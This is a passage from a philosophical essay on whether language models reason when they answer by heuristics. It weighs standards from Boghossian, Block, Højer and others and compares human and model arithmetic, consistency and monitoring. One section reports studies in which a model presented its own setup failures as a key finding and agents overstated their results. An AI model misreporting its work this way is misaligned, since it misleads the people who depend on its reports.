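Højer surveys definitions of reasoning and finds that most come down to thinking about something logically and systematically. A system that does this should respond to the logic of a problem and ignore changes that leave the logic alone. Højer treats a language model as a function that takes a text and gives a probability for every possible next token, and turns the requirement into a condition on that function:

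V(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

Here x is a text, t(x) is the same text after a change that preserves its logic, and κ gives the model's probabilities for the next token. V is the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each token's probability. Suppose a model gives "valid" 90% and "invalid" 10% for a syllogism about students, but 60% and 40% for the same syllogism about gardeners. Both probabilities differ by 0.3, so the distance is half of 0.6, or 0.3. The model passes if the distance never exceeds the tolerance, ε.

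A model that called every argument invalid would meet the first condition perfectly, so Højer adds a second. For a rule such as modus ponens, which takes us from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", the model must give the right conclusion a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is another tolerance.

This standard makes sense because if someone accepts an argument about students but rejects another of the same form about gardeners, something other than form must have influenced at least one verdict. But almost nobody passes if the tolerance is zero, as the experiments on syllogisms and the Wason task showed. With a looser tolerance, some models do better than people. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, judged almost every syllogism correctly whether or not its conclusion was believable. Højer traces the idea of invariance to Tversky and Kahneman, whose famous experiments showed how often people violate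 it.

Højer objects that nothing in a model's training guarantees consistency, and this objection doesn't depend on scores. But people don't seem to have that guarantee either, since children learn to reason partly from examples and may not end up consistent.

Højer supports the objection by describing models as Markov processes, meaning that the probabilities for the next token depend only on the text currently in the model's context window. This description is accurate, but it would also fit a program that did column addition without errors on the text in its own window. It therefore can't show that a system doesn't follow logical rules.

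One survey that Højer criticises also recognises *informal* reasoning, which relies on intuition, experience and common sense. Højer thinks this shows that researchers are unclear about what they mean by "reasoning". They may be, but people do use the word this broadly, and in that sense many heuristic answers are reasoning.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Someone remembers that it rained last night and concludes that the streets are wet. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), the philosopher Paul Boghossian argues that this is an inference only if the person takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason. Philosophers call this requirement the taking condition.

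Boghossian motivates it with a gloomy character who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", then thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The content of the first thought triggers the second, but he hasn't inferred one from the other, and it would be odd to criticise him for a bad inference. Boghossian wants an account of inference to explain how people acquire reasons for their beliefs, why those reasons can be good or bad, and why we can hold people responsible for them, and mere association doesn't explain any of these.

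The condition is less demanding than it sounds. In *What is inference?* (2012), Boghossian placed the inference about the streets between Kahneman's two systems, because it is conscious and voluntary but also quick and easy. Children can infer too, as when Jack sees Jill's bicycle leaning against a tree and concludes that she must be hiding behind another. People rarely notice any act of taking in such cases, so Boghossian calls it tacit, like knowing how to unlock a familiar phone. Non-human animals, the visual system and machines don't meet the condition. Boghossian writes that we don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning, though we may hold their designers, builders or users responsible.

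The usual objection is that the condition leads to an infinite regress, like the one in Lewis Carroll's story about Achilles and a tortoise who keeps demanding another premise before accepting a conclusion. If the person had to infer that the premises support the conclusion, that inference would need its own act of taking, which would need another inference, and so on. A second regress may arise when the person applies what they have taken to be true, because moving from "these premises support this conclusion" to the conclusion itself looks like another inference.

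Boghossian answers the first regress by saying that the most basic takings come from intuition, in which it simply strikes the person that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. He answers the second by pointing out that a tennis player can intend to hit a backhand whenever the ball comes to the left, and then do it without inferring anything from that intention.

Other philosophers would give up the condition. Wright (2012) accepts that appealing to processes below the level of the person can't rescue it, and concludes that we should drop it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't account for all the knowledge we normally think people gain by inference. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) proposes that a theory of inference should instead explain why some combinations of thoughts are absurd, such as "It rained,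 so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think they are wet."

*Inferential transitions* keeps the condition but makes it easier to meet. On this account, a mind tacitly takes its premises to support a conclusion if a rule built into its architecture guides it from one to the other and its thoughts are structured roughly like sentences. A machine might meet this version. Language models are a harder case because they learn most of their rules, rather than having them built in, and researchers disagree about how their internal states are structured.

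On Boghossian's own version of the taking condition, the adult who computes 36 + 60 − 1 is inferring and Claude isn't. The adult who recalls 8 × 4 isn't inferring either, since recalling an answer doesn't take a person from one belief to another. The critic may accept these verdicts, but they don't depend on whether anyone uses heuristics. Someone who picks 95 from a multiple-choice list takes the number's size and last digit to support that choice, so this person is reasoning by heuristics. A calculator that added flawlessly in columns would fail the condition for the same reason as Claude. A critic who relies on the condition therefore can't use it to defend E2 and doesn't need the evidence from inside models.

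The condition also excludes some people who seem to be reasoning, such as those who pick the wrong cards in the Wason task and use logic to justify their choice. They believe their reasons support the choice, but if matching led them to it, they didn't choose the cards because of those reasons.

Boghossian might say that machines are different because they have no tacit takings. But one piece of evidence for tacit takings in people is that they can naturally put "so" before their conclusions, and models routinely write "so" too. The critic then has to appeal to responsibility instead. But the fact that we don't hold machines responsible is about how people treat machines, and it leaves open what a machine would have to do for people to treat it differently.

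### Following one general algorithm

Fodor's account of formal reasoning requires a system to perform specified operations on the parts of a problem until it reaches the end. A survey that Højer quotes similarly defines formal reasoning as a "systematic and logical process that follows a set of rules and principles". This standard suits E2 best, because heuristics by definition lack an algorithm's guarantee. It also captures something valuable about reasoning, since a person who can add in columns can add numbers that nobody has added before.

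The verdicts are sensible for arithmetic. The adult who computes 36 + 60 − 1 passes, and the adult who recalls 8 × 4 doesn't. Claude's method fails for long sums, but passes for short ones if its size estimates are always close enough.

Outside mathematics and logic, however, requiring an algorithm excludes most of what people call reasoning, including nearly all the reasoning that detectives and doctors do. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, discuss abduction, which means inferring a likely explanation from evidence. A person who finds footprints by the window and a laptop missing might reasonably conclude that there has been a burglary, then learn that a friend borrowed the laptop. No procedure could have guaranteed the right answer from that evidence. Floridi and colleagues deny that language models reason, but they count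 this kind of inference as reasoning even when the conclusion is wrong.

It is also unclear what "following" an algorithm means if a system has several ways to reach an answer. Millière and Rathkopf describe experiments on small transformers that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that such a network can develop a general method while it still has memorised answers, which spoil its results on new problems until further training removes them. Other researchers found networks with several circuits for the same task at the end of training.

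Similarly, a person who knows how to work out 8 × 4 may still blurt out 28. If reasoning requires only having a general algorithm, this person meets the definition, and so do some of the networks. If the algorithm alone has to produce the answer, the person doesn't meet it whenever they recall an answer before working it out.

### Working the way people do

Floridi and colleagues rely partly on a comparison with people. They describe what models do as "stochastic pattern matching over the corpus of human culture" and say this differs significantly from how a human brain reasons. If someone asks a model why a car won't start on a cold morning, it may answer that the battery is the most likely cause. According to Floridi and colleagues, the model is reproducing the kind of explanation people write, without understanding cars or checking its answer against the world.

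Using people as the standard makes some sense, because they are the only undisputed examples of creatures that reason in language. The meaning of "reasoning" may also depend partly on what goes on inside them. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block mentions Hilary Putnam's idea that something can have all the usual signs of belonging to a kind and still not belong to it. Fool's gold, for example, looks like gold but is a different substance.

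But Block also gives a strong counterexample to the human standard. Suppose we meet Martians who behave just as people do. They trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that their minds work quite differently from ours throughout. One kind of mind might draw inferences directly from English sentences, for example, while the other translates them into a logical language first. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent. Millière and Rathkopf make the same complaint about judgments of models. They accept that researchers have to start from human abilities, but only as a guide to what to look for.

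People don't all do arithmetic the same way, either. Chinese and North American adults, for example, differ in how often they recall products from memory, and nobody says that one group can't multiply. Described loosely enough, Claude's addition resembles human recall, because both combine several partial influences, but a detailed enough description would distinguish any two people. Anyone who uses this standard therefore has to choose a level of detail and justify it.

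The human standard also undermines E2. If people solve logic puzzles by matching words, a model that matches words works the way people do and should count as reasoning. The most accurate models in Studdiford and Lupyan's experiments resembled people less, so by this standard a less accurate model might have a better claim to reasoning than a more accurate one.

### Succeeding on new cases

One could judge a system only by what it can do, regardless of how it works. Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* (2026) adopts a definition of this kind, in which intelligence is "the capacity to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, particularly novel ones". Biologists often judge animals this way. In one experiment Gilestro describes, bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. On their own turn, they rolled the closest ball, even though they had seen the other bee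 move one further away. They had evidently learned more than a sequence of movements to copy.

A similar standard for reasoning would be reliable success on new problems of a given kind. The adult who computes 36 + 59 as 36 + 60 − 1 meets this standard, and Claude probably does for short sums. A person who can multiply only by recalling memorized products does not.

Block's best-known example is a problem for any standard of this type. In it, a large team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keeps those in which one side's replies are sensible. A machine stores the list. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine picks a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types its next line. The machine can hold a sensible conversation about anything for an hour, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because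 all the cleverness in its replies belongs to the programmers.

Block compares a machine that converses by looking up stored replies to an imagined chess player, Jones, who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we know the method, we stop thinking Jones is a genius. Block concludes that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

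Nobody could build the machine, because by a rough estimate an hour's conversation would need about 10^1500 strings of sentences, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the example only has to be logically possible to refute a definition. Gilestro answers that any real system that passes a demanding test must be doing something more interesting than looking up answers. For example, Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes and was trained on some 30 to 100 times as much text, so it can't have stored all that text. Gilestro adds that a model can still memorise particular passages, and that ordinary file compression also saves space without any understanding.

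The two arguments are compatible. Block shows that success isn't the same as reasoning, and Gilestro shows that wide success is good evidence against a lookup table in systems people can build. One could also reply to Block that the questions are new only to the person asking them, since the machine has stored an answer to each one. That seems right, but to know it we have to look inside the machine or find out how the programmers made it, so the standard can't ignore the process completely.

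This supports critics who want to look inside models, but it doesn't support E2. Block excludes one kind of process and allows many others, including the Martians'. The machine lacks a certain "richness", which Block admits he can't define but thinks may involve abstract principles of learning and problem solving.

Heuristic bundles fall somewhere between the Martians and the toaster. Block also discusses Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. It ranked "father" above "everybody", so if someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind about their father. The program was a heuristic bundle, and Block calls it totally without intelligence. But its replies hardly depended on what the person had said about their father, whereas Llama3-8B's arithmetic neurons together use both numbers and usually single out the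 right answer. If both are heuristic bundles, the term is too broad to settle whether a system reasons.

### Which standards support E2

The table gives the verdict of each standard on the three cases, with logical invariance in a strict and a loose version.

| Standard | Claude on 36 + 59 | Adult who computes 36 + 60 − 1 | Adult who recalls 8 × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance, no tolerance | Excluded | Excluded, unless they never slip | Excluded, unless they never slip |
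| Invariance, some tolerance | Probably included | Included | Included |
| Taking premises to support the conclusion | Excluded | Included | Excluded |
| One general algorithm | Included for short sums, if its estimates are close enough | Included | Excluded |
| Working the way people do | Excluded | Included | Included |
| Success on new cases | Probably included for short sums | Included | Excluded |

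To defend E2, a critic needs a standard that heuristic answers fail because they are heuristic. Strict invariance and the general algorithm come closest, but they also exclude most everyday human reasoning. The taking condition and the human standard would exclude Claude even if it added numbers column by column, so they don't exclude it for using heuristics.

The critic's best option is to limit E2 to arithmetic and formal logic, where asking for an algorithm is reasonable and careful people can supply one. This narrower premise still wouldn't justify treating people and models differently when they use the same method. If Claude isn't reasoning when it combines an answer's rough size with its last digit, neither is a person who does the same to pick 95 from a list.

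### An inflated picture of people

The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" in 2013 for a mistake in comparing people with other species. As Millière and Rathkopf explain it, the mistake is to define psychological terms by the human case while exaggerating how well people do. Buckner later wrote about similar biases in judgments of machines. The same criticism applies to anyone who says that reasoning requires ignoring what an argument is about and assumes that people meet this requirement. It applies more mildly to the untested assumption in *GSM-Symbolic* about how steady a student's scores would be.

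Describing human reasoning accurately lowers the bar for models to the level people actually reach. Whether a model clears that bar is still an empirical question, and Millière and Rathkopf focus mainly on how researchers test this. One common mistake, which they call "auxiliary oversight", is to overlook the possibility that a system failed for some reason other than lacking the ability under test, such as mismatched instructions or too little computation.

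To illustrate the second, they ran an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who was making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". The model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions, but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. A researcher who had allowed only a few repetitions might have concluded that the model couldn't understand the sentence.

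Millière and Rathkopf also count interference between mechanisms as an outside cause of failure, as when memorised answers spoil the output of a general circuit. They answer the objection that such a system's ability is merely fragile by arguing that researchers can isolate the working circuit and show what it does. This is a good reason to credit the system with the ability, but it is less reassuring to people who use the system's answers, because the interference affects those answers too.

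Not every bundle of heuristics counts as competence. Millière and Rathkopf require "a robust, generalizable strategy" and exclude success due to luck, such as when the right answers happen to be common tokens. GPT-4's decoding of ciphers looks weak by this standard because it depended so much on how likely the message was. Llama 3.1 8B's conversion of large sums into months looks weak too. Anyone defending the models' competence would have to find an outside cause for these failures.

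### Conceding the performance and denying that it counts

Gilestro describes a different kind of unequal treatment, the "mimicry trap", in which critics admit that a system performs well but dismiss the performance as imitation. They start from the belief that a certain kind of being can't have an ability, and reinterpret whatever it does so that nothing can count as evidence against that belief.

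One of Gilestro's examples is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman. In 1772, printers in Boston refused to believe that she had written her poems. Eighteen prominent men questioned her and confirmed that she had. Thomas Jefferson later accepted that the poems existed under her name but denied that she was a poet. Gilestro stresses that the comparison with language models concerns only the form of the argument, and that the wrongs done to enslaved people are in no way comparable.

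A 2025 study by Loru and colleagues compared six language models with ordinary people at judging whether news sources were credible. According to Gilestro, the models agreed with expert ratings 85% to 97% of the time, while the people did no better than chance. Loru and colleagues nevertheless described the models' success as an illusion of knowledge, and said the people used different and less consistent indicators. The researchers could be right that the models relied on associations between words. But if a poor process counts against the models despite their accuracy, the same standard should apply to the people, who also used a poor process and were less accurate.

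Floridi and colleagues come close to denying that models reason whatever the models do. They expect models' explanations to become harder to distinguish from human ones, yet continue to deny that there is reasoning behind them. When a model outperforms people, they suggest that it has seen many similar examples. But they also say that coping with a puzzle that has a twist unlike anything in the training data could count as evidence of reasoning.

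Gilestro cites a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think that worked through 700 open problems from a collection by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It found new solutions to five of them, which mathematicians checked and confirmed. These solutions are hard to explain by saying that the model had already seen the answers. If Floridi and colleagues stand by their criterion, results like this should make them less confident.

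To avoid the trap, Gilestro says, a critic should state in advance a practical test that would also count as evidence of intelligence in people and animals, and then accept the result. The exclusion argument can partly meet this demand, because researchers could refute E1 for a particular task by finding a general procedure inside the model, as they largely did for addition in Llama 3.1 8B. The argument is less consistent, because its defenders seldom apply E2 to people.

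### What an inconsistency proves

A teacher who gives two students different marks for identical answers has been unfair, but we can't tell from that alone which mark was right. Similarly, if a critic says that a model doesn't reason because it uses heuristics, but that a person who also uses them does, the critic must change at least one verdict unless the two differ in some other relevant way. The critic could decide that the model reasons after all, or that the person doesn't.

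Denying that either the person or the model is reasoning is easy to defend when the person merely recalls 8 × 4, but harder when the person is the radiologist reading an X-ray or the investor who divides savings equally for a good reason. Those two cases best support P2, the premise that people are reasoning when they answer by heuristics, though a critic can still reject it without contradiction.

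Block considers a similar challenge. What if people turned out to process information just as the lookup machine does? Block isn't sure what to say, but suggests that if the meaning of "intelligence" depends on what people do, we would have to admit that the machine was intelligent. Block compares the challenge to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can agree that God would then exist and still be an atheist. Block can likewise agree that the machine would then be intelligent and still deny that it is, because there is overwhelming evidence that people don't work that way.

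People often do answer by heuristics, at least in logic and in everyday judgment. If the meaning of "reasoning" depends on human examples, this is a reason to conclude that some reasoning is heuristic, and so to give up E2. But it doesn't show that a model's heuristics are similar enough to human ones to count as reasoning.

Denying reasoning to both the radiologist and the model also weakens the argument that we shouldn't trust a model's answers because it doesn't reason. If the radiologist doesn't reason either, and we trust the radiologist because of a good record, then failing to reason isn't in itself a ground for distrust. A critic would have to show that the model's heuristics are less reliable than the radiologist's.

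### Whether models can share the defence of human competence

In 1981, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment could show people to be irrational in their basic competence, even though their mistakes might seem to count against their ability to reason, just as models' mistakes do. He held that we ultimately have to rely on ordinary people's considered intuitions about particular inferences to decide which rules of reasoning are correct. Psychologists have to use the same intuitions to describe human competence, much as linguists work out a language's grammar from what its speakers find acceptable. On Cohen's view, the correct rules and the rules of human competence must therefore be the same. If people give wrong answers in an experiment, they may have fallen for an illusion, lacked some education or slipped in applying what they know, or the experimenter may have judged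 them by the wrong rule.

This argument is controversial even when applied to people. Someone may think it over and still expect black after a run of reds at roulette, but that doesn't make the inference good. Cohen could answer that the person hasn't considered enough cases, but the more reflection this defence requires, the less we can learn from it about how people ordinarily think.

Cohen's argument doesn't extend to language models, because nobody treats their intuitions as the source of the rules of logic. If every model accepted an invalid form of argument, we would say the models were wrong. Models learn from text in which people express their intuitions, but they could learn those intuitions badly, which would be a fault in their competence. A critic who accepts Cohen's argument can therefore presume that people are competent and ask for evidence that models are, without applying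 a double standard.

A more modest defence, that a wrong answer may have a cause other than lack of competence, can also apply to models. Researchers have to establish this case by case, and for models they can sometimes do so directly. Feucht and colleagues recovered correct sums from Llama 3.1 8B when it named the wrong month. This is better evidence of competence than psychologists usually have for a person who picks the wrong card, but it is evidence only that the model can add, not that it can convert sums into months.

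## Differences between human and model heuristics that bear on the comparison

A model can be competent at a task and still differ from people in ways that undermine the parity argument, whose third premise (P3) is that no difference between the two cases matters to the verdict. Critics have proposed several differences that might matter. Some no longer hold for the models of 2026, and others are real but have little to do with reasoning.

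### Following a procedure on demand

Someone who doubts their answer to 36 + 59 can take a pencil and do the sum in columns. A critic could say that people use heuristics as shortcuts but can follow the full procedure if they have to, whereas a model has only the shortcuts.

People follow procedures less well than this suggests. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978), John Seely Brown and Richard Burton showed that many of children's wrong answers in subtraction come from carefully following a faulty procedure rather than from carelessness. They called such a fault a bug. A common bug is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. A child who does this answers 145 instead of 135 to 253 − 118, but gets 258 − 113 right because it needs no borrowing. Brown and Burton's computer program searched for such bugs in the work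 of about 1,300 schoolchildren.

The faulty rule is a heuristic because it ignores which digit is on top and works only on some problems. A teacher would say the child had learned the wrong rule, and would be unlikely to conclude that the child can't reason.

Adults who know the right procedure still make mistakes when it is long. William Shanks spent years calculating pi by hand and published 707 decimal places in 1873. The digits were wrong from the 528th onwards, and nobody noticed the error until D. F. Ferguson recalculated pi in the 1940s.

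The best-known test of models on long procedures is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They used four puzzles that they could make steadily larger. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten.

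Models that reason at length did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds failed completely on the largest. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models started to write less, although they had room to write more. The most damaging result was that the models still failed at about the same number of discs when the researchers put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so they seemed unable to follow a procedure even when given one.

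Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the longest solutions could exceed the models' output limits, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the moves for the Tower of Hanoi, models could write one that worked for 15 discs.

The output limit can't explain all the failures. Eight discs take only 255 moves, which fit easily within the limit, but in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that models still struggled at around eight discs even when they could give their solutions in stages. The objection about the river was right, however. When given only solvable versions, the models could get more than 100 pairs of travellers across.

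A solver can also know the procedure for a long puzzle and still fail to complete it. If each move has a probability *p* of being right, and mistakes are independent, the probability of *n* perfect moves is *p*ⁿ. For 1,023 moves, this is about 90% when *p* is 99.99% but only about 36% when *p* is 99.9%. *The Illusion of Thinking* had no human participants, but probably few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake.

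Meyerson and colleagues reduced execution errors in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They had a language model choose one move at a time and settled each move by a vote among repeated attempts. The system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The researchers had supplied the strategy and divided up the work, so the result demonstrates accurate execution but does not show whether the model would have chosen that method.

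Models now also write very long proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The checker would have rejected it if a single inference had broken the rules.

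It is no longer plausible that a model with written steps and a checker has only shortcuts. But a proof produced this way comes from a whole system that can try again after an error. It doesn't show how often the model goes wrong on a first try, or what it does in one forward pass, where it has no time to switch to a longer method. A person who must answer within a second can't switch to column arithmetic either, so people and models are more alike in their quick answers than the critic assumes.

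### Choosing a method and checking the result

A procedure is useful only to someone who notices when they need it. To compare how people and models do this, Li and colleagues collected 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud about 30 problems and 450 written chains of thought from 15 models on the same problems. One problem was to explain why a close friend might take a day or two to answer messages but be warm in person. They then used GPT-4.1 to score each record for 28 elements of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts, on a scale from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present).

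The models used every element of reasoning that people used, and used most of them more often. Even checking a step against some criterion was more common in models, with an average length-adjusted score of 0.67, compared with 0.41 for people. But people more often considered their circumstances and their own knowledge and abilities.

People and models differed most clearly in how they reasoned when they got a problem wrong. People's reasoning tended to become disjointed, and their average score for logical coherence dropped from 1.81 to 1.02, while the models' reasoning stayed highly coherent. You can therefore often tell from a person's reasoning that they are lost, but this is much harder to tell from a model's.

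The models also tended to start building a solution before working out what the problem was. Telling the strongest models to follow the order of steps used in successful attempts raised their accuracy on open-ended problems by 9.7 percentage points, but the same instruction made weaker models less accurate. The strong models evidently could take those steps but didn't usually do so without being told. Similarly, people who score well on tests of cognitive ability resist belief bias better than others only when told to reason logically.

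These comparisons have weaknesses. Li and colleagues point out that people thinking aloud leave out steps they have practised a lot. A model's written reasoning may also not match its internal computation. The comparisons used open models from 2025, which were far behind the best of 2026.

The strongest recent models still have trouble monitoring their work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its staff's jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

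A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. On research tasks, they relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found a related problem in agents trying to invent a method for training models. The best agent achieved 15% of the improvement of a recent human method, and the agents overstated their results in their write-ups.

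A defender of the parity argument can correctly reply that people also stop at the first idea and overrate their own work, but Epoch compared the models with skilled employees, and by that standard the difference is real. The difference is relevant to reasoning because, if using a heuristic is rational only where it works, a reasoner needs some way to notice when it has stopped working. Poor monitoring is therefore a better objection to P3 than the claim that models can't follow procedures. It is a matter of degree, though, since the reasoning model o1 did write more when a task was unfamiliar.

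### Giving the same answer twice

Some critics think that a reasoner should reliably give the right answer, and that models fail to do so on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues designed *Humanity's First Exam* to measure such failures. Its 544 questions come in families of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

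The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the answers right on a single try. Under a stricter rule, a model gets credit for a family of four question variants only if it answers all four correctly on each of four tries. The five models averaged 85.8% under this rule. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time, so the models' mistakes must cluster in a few families. But the same models scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they could sometimes answer the questions they got wrong.

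This is evidence of unreliability, but only part of it concerns reasoning. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had got wrong during development, which makes the exam harder for models than a random set of easy questions. They chose tasks that most people can do, but that doesn't mean most people would get all 16 right.

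The best data on people's own consistency come from other tasks, and they show poor consistency. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews research showing that examiners disagree with one another, and with themselves when they mark the same work again. In one study, 28 people graded programming assignments using the same marking guide. They hardly agreed at all, and individual graders were inconsistent even on work they had already marked.

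Models can be far more consistent at this kind of task. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) reports a test in which Claude, Gemini and GPT models marked 165 assignments five times each. The models scored between 0.968 and 0.999 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement between repeated marks, though consistent marks can still be wrong. The GPT model was the least consistent, and kept the assignment in the same grade band in 86.7% of cases.

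Models are less stable on questions of opinion. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that eight models contradicted their own earlier answers on an average of 13% of items, ranging from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A fair comparison would ask the same people the same questions twice. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) uses data of this kind for other questions, from a survey in which 622 people answered 14 political questions and most answered again ten days later. Even this kind of comparison would slightly favour people, because they may remember their first answers, whereas a model usually starts afresh.

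A model can also give consistent answers that differ from people's. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models on 258 psychological experiments about common-sense judgment. When the researchers split the human participants into two groups, one group's average answers predicted the other's with an R² of 0.93 on text experiments. The best model reached only 0.59 in predicting people's answers, although models varied little when asked the same question repeatedly. These figures are based on group averages, so they don't show how often one person would change their answer.

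Inconsistency therefore doesn't separate people from models in general. It probably still counts against models on easy questions with a definite answer, mainly where they have to interpret pictures, but it counts against people on marking. In either case, it is better evidence of whether a person or model has a dependable ability than of how they reached a particular answer. A person who gets a type of problem right 15 times out of 16 may have reasoned well each of those 15 times.

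### Learning a rule and keeping it

Models need far more language than children do. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), Michael Frank estimated that a model receives 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as a child. Frank suggested that children might need less because they already have some concepts, see and touch what people are talking about, and learn through conversation.

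How many examples a learner needs doesn't determine what it learns, so this gap doesn't by itself show that models accumulate cases while children learn rules. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a small network in which Nanda and colleagues saw a general method for clock-like addition replace memorised answers. The network needed about 10,000 passes through its training examples before it could do almost all the sums it had never seen. A child needs far less practice to learn the clock, but the network's method works just as well once learned.

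The amount of training text also matters less if a model can learn a new rule quickly after training. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish "crystallized" understanding, which a model acquires in training, from "fluid" understanding, which would let it find the principle behind a new kind of problem while working on it. A model's weights normally stay fixed when people use it, so it has to work out the new rule from the text or pictures it is given.

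Earlier models often adapted badly when the rules changed. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys studies in which models stuck to familiar patterns after such a change, and in which old information interfered with newer updates much more than it does in people. Many of these studies used models that are now several generations old.

The best current models are much better at learning within a task. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts a solver in an unfamiliar environment, where it has to find out how things work. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation reports that the model used its actions more efficiently than the foundation's human baseline on 96% of the levels. This result makes it hard to maintain that models can't learn a new rule from a little experience.

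Models may be less able than people to retain a rule they have learned. *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reports that when Epoch AI had models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, there was little evidence that they learned from experience. People can usually get better at a game by playing it, and most would expect to remember next week at least some of what they learned today.

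Language models forget between conversations, and most people don't. This difference is large, but it doesn't determine whether someone is reasoning at a given moment. In 1953, surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison to treat his severe epilepsy. Afterwards he could form hardly any lasting memories of new facts and events. Yet Scoville and Milner reported in *Loss of recent memory after bilateral hippocampal lesions* (1957) that he scored 112 on an intelligence test, slightly higher than before the operation. He could clearly still reason, even if he couldn't remember his conclusions the next day. Anyone who says a model can't reason because it forgets between conversations would have to say the same of him.

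### Several mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz think that models have internal structures that resemble understanding but, unlike people, use many kinds of mechanism in parallel. A model may have both a general procedure and shallow heuristics for the same task, and either may affect a given answer.

One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players capture an opponent's discs by trapping them between their own, so one move can change the colour of many squares. The model still learned to produce legal moves, even in games with an opening the researchers had left out of its training.

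Nanda and colleagues could read the state of all 64 squares from the model's internal activity by looking for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. When researchers altered the internal record of a square, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one. So the model was tracking the board and using that record to choose its moves.

Towards the end of a game, though, the model seemed to rely less on its record of the board. Nanda and colleagues suggested it switches to simpler heuristics when few squares are left. If so, two correct moves in the same game could come from quite different processes, and someone who saw only the moves couldn't tell which process produced each one.

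Like models, people use a mixture of methods for arithmetic, recalling some sums and calculating others. They can also use methods in parallel, as when a check for odd and even numbers races against recall. The difference is clearer when people calculate deliberately, because working memory makes it hard to carry out two long calculations at once, whereas thousands of neurons can contribute to a model's answer in one forward pass. But human recall also seems to combine many influences at once, so Beckmann and Queloz's contrast depends on which kind of human thinking they compare with the forward pass.

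Mixing heuristics with a general procedure makes it harder to say what produced an answer. Suppose someone calculates 36 + 60 − 1 while having a hunch that the answer ends in 5. We would normally say that they worked the answer out, provided that they would have gone with the calculation if the two had disagreed. Researchers could apply the same test to a model by finding problems on which its heuristics and its general procedure give different answers. People don't always pass this test, since they often judge a syllogism by whether its conclusion is believable rather than whether it follows from the premises.

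Beckmann and Queloz similarly recommend asking which mechanisms a particular model uses for a particular task, instead of ranking language models as a class.

### Contact with the world

Another objection is that models know the world only through text. In the Scientific American article *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi imagines a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but has never encountered a body. The doctor's diagnoses might sound right, but patients would lose confidence once they knew how the doctor had learned medicine.

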